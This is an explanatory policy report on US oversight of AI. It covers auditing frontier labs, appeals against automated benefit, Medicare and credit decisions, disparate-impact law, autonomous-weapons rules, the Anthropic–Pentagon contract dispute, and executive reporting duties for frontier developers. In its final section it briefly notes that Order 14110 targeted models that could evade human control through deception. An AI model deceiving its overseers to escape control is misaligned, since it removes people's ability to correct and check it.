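Even an independent auditor can do little without access to a company's confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could assess the leading AI companies, found that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. These assessors can't see tests that a company ran but left out of its report, or models it uses only internally. The study proposes secure access to confidential information, continuing checks, and audits of the whole organization as well as its products. Companies have reason to protect their trade secrets and model files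 from a careless auditor, and they could do so by having auditors work on company premises and computers. Financial auditors have long read confidential ledgers under a duty of secrecy.

Even an honest auditor with full access can give people too much confidence if they hear only that the model "passed its audit." Suppose auditors test the fraud model on 300 honest claims and it flags none of them. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 990 wrong flags among 99,000 honest claimants. The vendor may also update the model a week later, or the agency may start using it for a different benefit, and the audit would not have covered either change.

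*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses part of the problem with a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", which describe what a reader has to assume to trust an audit's conclusions. At a low level, for instance, the reader may have to take the company's word that it showed the auditors everything relevant. An auditor could also report the version tested, the number of tests and an expiry date for the result. The agency would then know when it needed a new audit, but someone would still need the authority to make the agency pay for one.

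## What can a person do about a harmful automated decision?

An audit can show that a model is wrong about thousands of people, but to recover lost income, those people need a way to challenge the decisions made about them. No general federal law lets people challenge a decision just because a computer helped make it. They have to rely on older laws, each of which covers only some kinds of decision.

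| Route | What the person must show | What they can win | Does a human decide again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal inside an agency | The decision was wrong on the facts or the rules | A new decision, and usually the missed payments | Yes |
| Court review | The agency broke the law or lacked enough evidence | Usually an order to decide again | Yes, after the judge's ruling |
| Constitutional due process | The government took a benefit away without fair procedures | Better notice, a hearing or changes to the system | Usually |
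| Privacy Act | A federal record about them is wrong | A correction; money for financial losses if the agency broke the act willfully | Only about the record |
| Credit law | A lender refused them credit | Specific reasons | No |
| Civil rights law | Intentional discrimination or, under some laws, unjustified unequal results | A job, loan or home; lost pay; changes to the practice | A judge or jury rules on the discrimination claim |
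| Complaint to the FTC | Nothing, but the FTC doesn't have to act | Sometimes refunds or limits on the company | No |

### Appeals, courts and due process

The roofer whose disability payments stopped after a fraud model scored him 87 should start with the agency. Under Social Security's procedure, which is typical, he has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. If that fails, he can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who looks at the evidence afresh. He can explain his three changes of address and his doctor's unusual number of patients. These rights come from benefits law, so he has them even if the agency decides that M-25-21's appeal practice doesn't apply.

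After his last appeal inside the agency, the roofer can sue in federal court. The judge will decide only whether the agency followed the law and had "substantial evidence" for its decision, which is a fairly low bar. If the agency relied on a score that nobody could explain, the judge would probably send the case back to the agency for a new decision. The roofer would then get his human review, perhaps a year or two after his payments stopped.

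He could also argue that the agency denied him due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires before the government takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could generally stop disability payments before holding a hearing. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes that a better one would prevent, and what the better procedure would cost the government.

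The Court allowed the delay in *Mathews* partly because disability decisions relied on doctors' reports, which it considered dependable. A fraud model that is wrong in 85 percent of its flags is much less dependable, so the roofer would have a good argument for an earlier hearing. The government would reply that waiting for a hearing lets real fraud continue.

A due process case can also change the system for everyone. In 2016 a federal judge ruled against Idaho over a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had built the formula on unreliable data, and people whose budgets fell had no good way to contest the result.

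The Privacy Act would help the roofer less. He could ask to see his file, unless the agency had exempted its investigative records, and he could have a wrong address corrected. But his three addresses are accurate, and the mistake is in the model's inference from them. Courts generally don't let people use the act to reargue an agency's judgment. The 1988 matching rule probably doesn't cover the score either.

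### Medicare's rules for private insurers

Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. About half of the people in Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private insurers to provide the coverage. These insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient.

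Under a rule that took effect in 2024, the insurers must follow Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's own medical history and doctor's notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, explained that year that under the rule an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but can't end coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. The Biden administration later proposed more explicit protections against discrimination by AI, but CMS left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

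In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests, or 6.4 percent of the total, according to an analysis of CMS data by the health policy group KFF. Patients and doctors used the right to appeal for 11.7 percent of those refusals and won at least partly in 81.7 percent of the appeals. The data don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

Appeal results do not show that four in five refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal strong cases and often add missing documents. The health department's inspector general examined a sample of refusals from 2019 and found that 13 percent of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Even so, if most people whose requests are wrongly refused never appeal, a right of appeal corrects only a small part of the problem.

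### The 2026 pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, had rarely required advance approval. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers about a dozen treatments, and six private companies review the requests for approval with the help of AI.

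Suppose a woman in Ohio needs a steroid injection in her spine for back pain. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out what happens:

1. Her doctor sends a request to the contractor. The doctor may skip this step, but the contractor will then review the bill before Medicare pays it.
2. The contractor normally answers within three days. Software alone can't refuse the request, because a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.
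3. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a reviewer.
4. The woman can have the injection anyway, once the doctor has warned her that Medicare may not pay. If Medicare rejects the bill, she or the doctor can appeal.

The formal appeal therefore comes only after the treatment. A patient who can't risk having to pay for the injection depends on the resubmissions.

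Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do more than confirm the first result. About 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first (about 22 of every 38). But the figures cover one state for a short time, and they don't show whether the remaining refusals were right.

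Elsewhere, patients had trouble getting any answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. One request had waited 83 days. EFF found that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, had told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

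Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS warned four of the six contractors between January and March. CMS said the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters and some of Virtix's letters were blank or incomplete. A doctor who isn't given reasons can only guess what to add to the next request. The contractors that replied mostly blamed the rushed start.

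The contractors also earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS tries to offset this incentive to refuse requests with audits and lower payments for inaccurate decisions, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But EFF found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. The penalty for lost appeals may also be weak, because if patients in the pilot appealed as often and as successfully as those in Medicare Advantage, contractors would lose their payment for about one refusal in ten.

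CMS defends the pilot by saying it covers treatments with a history of fraud and overuse, some of which can hurt patients who don't need them. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarizes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Use of spinal steroid injections fell 15 percent and use of the other targeted treatments fell about 20 percent, while treatments that CMS had dropped from the pilot showed no significant change. The effect weakened after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether patients had missed necessary care or avoided wasteful care, which is the most important question to answer before expanding the program.

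Congress has not settled the pilot's future. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it in a party-line vote in July. A month earlier, a Republican-led House committee had voted to defund it, but that bill stalled. The stopgap law that funds the pilot expires on December 11, 2026.

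### Credit law requires reasons

If the roofer applies for a car loan and a lender's model rejects him, he has a right to an explanation. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and saying only that he didn't reach its minimum score isn't enough.

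The reasons a lender gives must be factors the model actually used, even if their connection to repayment is unclear. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a letter may say only "length of residence". The roofer would learn that his moves had hurt his application, but the lender would have no duty to have a person listen to his reasons for moving.

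If the reason given for a decision is false because of an error in a person's credit report, the person can dispute the error under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that the law also requires notices for some insurance and employment decisions.

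In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same duty and a 2024 one on algorithmic scores for workers, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law group. The bureau held that it should keep guidance only if the guidance was lawful and reduced the burden of compliance. The regulation itself still requires specific reasons, so a lender that uses its algorithm as an excuse for not giving them is still breaking the law, though the CFPB is less likely to tell it so.

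### Civil rights law and the April 2025 order

A person can sue over intentional discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing, but intent is hard to prove when a statistical model made the decision. Suppose a hiring model isn't given applicants' race but rejects people with long commutes. As a result, it passes 40 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. Perhaps nobody intended this, so the applicants' best claim would be disparate impact, which the Supreme Court first recognized in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and Congress wrote into employment law in 1991.

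The applicants would first have to show that the model caused the gap. The employer could then defend the model as job-related and necessary for the business, for example by showing that people with long commutes often miss urgent shifts. The applicants could still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful method with a smaller gap. If they won, they could get jobs, back pay and changes to the model.

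On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review those already under way. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), states that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever groups have different results. It argues that employers respond by balancing their workforces by race and abandoning useful tests, and that this hurts qualified applicants and violates the Constitution's promise of equal treatment.

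Critics say the order misdescribes the law, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls it a fundamental misunderstanding. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* points out that a gap in outcomes between groups doesn't by itself make an employer liable, because the employer can show business necessity. The administration has a better point about costs, since an employer may drop a good test to avoid years in court even if it would eventually win. But without disparate-impact claims, an employer could keep using a model that rejects one group far more often for no good reason, as long as nobody could prove intent to discriminate.

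The order can't repeal a statute, but it has changed what agencies do. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, told staff that September to close pending disparate-impact complaints. Workers can still sue on their own. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 proceed together with an age discrimination claim over Workday's screening software.

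The Justice Department also rescinded disparate-impact rules for programs that receive federal money, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue to enforce such rules. So if a federally funded program uses a model that wrongly flags one racial group more often, the people harmed have to rely on agencies that no longer want to bring the case.

The change went further in lending. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test", its version of disparate impact, from the credit rules, which had included it since 1977. The bureau concluded that the credit statute bans only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which warned that the change would increase the risk of harm from lending algorithms, sued in May with three other organizations. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that they didn't ask the court to suspend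 the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, and that briefing will continue until January 2027. Some states still allow disparate-impact claims under their own laws.

### Rite Aid and the Federal Trade Commission

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) reports that the company did not assess the system's accuracy or bias. The system produced thousands of false matches, often of women and people of color. Staff had been told to act on matches, and they followed these shoppers around the store, called the police or accused them of theft, according to Carrier Management (2023).

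According to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024), this was the first case in which the FTC treated discriminatory use of AI as an unfair business practice. The commission must generally show that a practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A shopper can't avoid a false match by being careful, and Rite Aid could have tested the system before using it.

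Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December 2023. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) announced a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images and any models it had built from them. According to Steptoe, it would have to monitor the results, notify people and handle their complaints if it used a similar system again. The shoppers received no money, and they couldn't have brought the case themselves, because only the FTC can enforce the law it used.

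The commission has since become more selective. It still acts against false claims about AI, and it finalized an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. But it has curtailed "enforcement related to the actual capabilities of AI products", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on a different concern, that AI companies may deliberately make their systems' answers less accurate. A company that falsely advertises an unbiased face scanner can therefore still expect FTC action, but a store that makes no promises and uses the scanner carelessly is probably less likely to face it than Rite Aid was.

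## How much human control is required over weapons and intelligence?

If a weapon mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank, the strike can't be reversed on appeal the way a loss of benefits sometimes can, so human control has to work before the weapon fires. The Defense Department's main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. For intelligence work, a framework accompanying a Biden-era memorandum had banned certain uses of AI, but President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

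### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, issued the current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by who chooses the target:

| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: engages only targets that an operator selected | A missile that homes in on a tank its crew chose | No |
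| Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No, if it attacks only objects and defends bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | A jammer that disables drones by itself | No, if it acts only against equipment |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks those it finds | Yes, before development and again before use |

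An operator can select a single target or a group, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too broad, and a drone with that instruction is autonomous because the drone selects which tank to hit.

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those used against objects. A gun that guards a base by shooting at people would need the senior review, even with an operator supervising it.

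The directive binds only the Defense Department, and it leaves out cyber operations, mines and unarmed vehicles. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide policy governs autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

Scharre led the group that drafted the original policy in 2012, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) called the 2023 version the first major update since then. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called it "a clarification, not a major change". Both versions use the same central phrase about human judgment. In the 2023 version, Hicks added the department's AI principles, a working group to support reviews, and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

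The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version dropped that safeguard, but it would classify a weapon designed to do this as autonomous, so the weapon would normally need the senior review.

### The senior review

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military can use it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

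For the tank-hunting drone, reviewers would first ask whether a commander can limit where and for how long it searches. If the drone can't finish the attack within those limits, it must break off or request more operator input. Reviewers would also check the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the testing plans, and a preliminary legal review.

Before approving the drone, the officials need evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to fool it. Operators must have clear ways to switch functions on and off, and engineers must be able to reprogram the drone quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A substantial change to its software, targets or surroundings requires a new review, so approval to hunt tanks in a desert wouldn't necessarily cover using the same drone in a city.

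Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the working group assembles the information and senior officials are "ultimately making the call". The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the military services must still conduct their separate legal reviews.

### Should a person approve every strike?

Suppose a commander picks a valley, a six-hour period and one model of tank, then launches the drone. In the fifth hour, the drone finds a tank of that model and destroys it without further human approval. This could satisfy the directive, because the commander used judgment about the place, the time and the type of target. But a family might have parked beside the tank in the fourth hour, after the commander had made those choices.

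The case for allowing weapons to fire without human approval is strongest when people are too slow. If twenty missiles approach a ship within one minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the officer can approve only six. Jamming can also cut the link to a drone, which would make the drone useless if it needs approval to fire. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports another argument, that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

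Requiring approval would not guarantee good judgment. An officer who approves fifty proposed targets an hour has little time to judge each one, much like a caseworker with two hundred flags to clear in a morning.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouched by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that people make terrible mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorized his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired on the wrong location, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in those reports might have helped.

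Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. That suggests a rule based on setting and target, which would permit automatic missile defense but require a person's approval for strikes on people or in places where civilians are likely to be. The Pentagon's exemptions already follow part of this logic. For weapons that aren't exempt, the directive requires a review but doesn't specify how much human involvement is needed.

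The vagueness of "appropriate" is useful because a missile interceptor and a drone over a town need different amounts of supervision, but it also makes violations hard to identify. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that Hicks missed a chance to clarify the phrase. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

### Principles for all military AI

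In February 2020, the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles, which apply to the department's AI generally as well as to weapons:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design.
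- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The general scope matters because much military AI recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Suppose a program combines drone video with phone records and proposes 300 buildings to bomb in a day. If an officer approves each one and a pilot drops the bombs, the program may not count as an autonomous weapon, in which case it would not get senior review. The traceability and reliability principles would still apply, but neither sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time to examine a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat this chain of software as a weapon system in its own right.

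### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It covered military and intelligence systems that OMB's memoranda exempt, and a companion framework listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid. In summary, they could not use AI to:

- target or track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress speech or access to a lawyer
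- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion
- infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who take responsibility for the estimate
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
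- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a clear warning
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Several of these bans repeated existing law, and words such as "unlawfully" and "solely" were open to interpretation. For example, an agency could still track a protester if it had an additional reason. The bans on unsupervised casualty estimates and unlabeled AI reports added more, because they specified what a person had to do.

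Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also called NSPM-11. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the Biden policy had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single vendors.

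NSPM-11 has no comparable list of banned uses. It prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. Systems must be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the civil liberties language as "lip service". That judgment may prove too harsh, because Trump also ordered a policy for national security systems that should match M-25-21 where appropriate. If officials carry over M-25-21's minimum practices, intelligence analysts could get testing and training rules that NSPM-11 doesn't contain. But Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see all the rules.

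He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and told it to review the directive every year. No new version appears to have been made public by early December. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they may see an update before the public does.

### Nuclear weapons

Official statements are clearest about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence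 had urged Washington to seek such an affirmation from its rivals.

These are political commitments, and a later government can abandon them. The fiscal 2025 defense act put part of the idea into law as a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The statement remains in law despite the rescission of Biden's memorandum, but it contains no penalty.

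Even under an absolute ban on AI launch decisions, a president could order a launch because of an AI system's mistake. The system could misread satellite data and report an attack that isn't happening, and a president with a few minutes to respond might believe it. The phrase "informing and executing" in the 2022 commitments covers this risk.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the events that followed, based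 on the appeals court's opinion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
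| September 25 | The appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion |

Trump had also told all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon argued that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law. A commander planning an operation can't easily ask a supplier whether the contract allows it, and a refusal at the wrong moment could endanger troops. Officials, unlike a company's executives, also answer to the President and Congress. NSPM-11 later made this government policy and requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

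Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses would not have fully ruled out either one. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and the directive that restrains them belongs to the Defense Department, which wanted Anthropic's limits removed. Agencies can often buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and AI can combine millions of those records into profiles.

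The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another company's model. The supply chain measure went further by also restricting defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on separate legal designations, and the courts reached different results.

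In August, a federal judge in Northern California ruled for Anthropic on one supply chain risk designation. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The September ruling concerned the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law. The majority did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be wise. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson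 dissented.

Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. No later ruling appears to have become public by early December. Unless a court changes the September decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's win in California. Other suppliers now know that they could lose more than one contract if they insist on similar limits, so it matters more whether Congress sets its own.

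### What the defense bills would change

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons in its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added requirements that an inspector could check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

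The log from the drone in the valley might show that the drone classified the tank correctly but never registered the family's car. Investigators could then look for the same error in other drones. The current directive requires that staff be able to audit the technology, but it doesn't expressly require a record of every target choice.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The committee's text refers to "ultimate human responsibility", which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each strike. A commander could be responsible for everything a drone did without seeing any of its targets beforehand. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous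 weapons and AI, even as it tried to regulate these weapons.

The committee would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It did not adopt a proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

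The House version would require guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would include the program that proposes 300 buildings a day as targets, which the directive's senior review may not cover. A separate bill, S. 4697, would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own. The directive's definition requires a weapon to both select and engage them.

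The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the autonomy of uncrewed ships and on standards for autonomous defenses against small drones. None of these clauses was law when negotiators released their compromise on December 8. If the compromise is enacted, only the clauses that negotiators kept can become binding.

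The provisions in force mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. The fiscal 2025 act ordered periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act covers notices of waivers under the directive and amended the reporting requirement to include legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Congress can therefore learn that the deputy secretary waived a senior review, but the notice doesn't prevent the weapon from going forward.

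Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that, two months after Hegseth proposed the new command, officials had set deadlines for it.

### Who can check a classified program?

The public usually can't find out which weapons went through the senior review, what the tests found or how officials interpreted "appropriate". Secrecy is often justified, since an enemy who knew that a drone mistakes certain trucks for tanks could use those trucks as decoys. But secrecy also hides ordinary failures, and the people best placed to report a mistaken strike may be dead or living in an enemy country.

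The department's lawyers examine each weapon's legality, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sets testing standards and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them. The Senate committee wanted to give that office a larger role in checking autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office could therefore have to test more systems with far fewer people.

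The department's inspector general has more independence, but the defense secretary can block an audit of certain sensitive operations or intelligence matters to protect national security. The inspector general must then report the decision to Congress. GAO can examine many classified defense programs, though the law limits its power to sue for records of intelligence activities.

The congressional defense and intelligence committees are the main outside check on military and intelligence uses of AI. Their members can question officials in closed hearings and cut a program's funds. But they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them, and few have the time or training to examine a target-recognition model. Technical staff with security clearances and access to the target logs could compare a sample of the targets a weapon selected with what investigators later found on the ground. The committees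 could then publish the number of reviews, waivers and serious incidents each year without naming a weapon or a place.

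## What does the executive branch ask of the companies that build the most capable models?

Since 2023, the executive branch has asked companies that build frontier models to test them, report on them and, most recently, let officials examine them before release. Only one of the measures below created a legal duty for developers in general, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

| Date | Measure | What it asked of developers | Legally binding? |
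|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | Test models before release and share safety information | No |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Report large training runs and safety test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| August 2024 | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Give government testers early access | No |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Give the government up to 30 days with certain models | No |
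| August 2026 | Testing framework | Details not public | No |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Set up internal controls, checks, audits and board oversight | No |

### The commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They also promised to share safety information with each other and the government, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, and protect the "weights" of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

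The commitments set no minimum standard for a test, so a company could keep its promise with either a six-month study by independent biologists or a short contract with one consultant. Most of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the sixteen companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they had kept their promises. The average was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so some of those low scores may reflect secrecy more than carelessness, but outsiders could not tell which.

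### The reporting duty under Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden said that safe AI required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". To make companies report on their most powerful models, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses a valid request under the act can face a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

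The order required a company to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. It was aimed at models that could pose serious security risks, for example by evading human control through deception.

Until Commerce wrote a new definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent.

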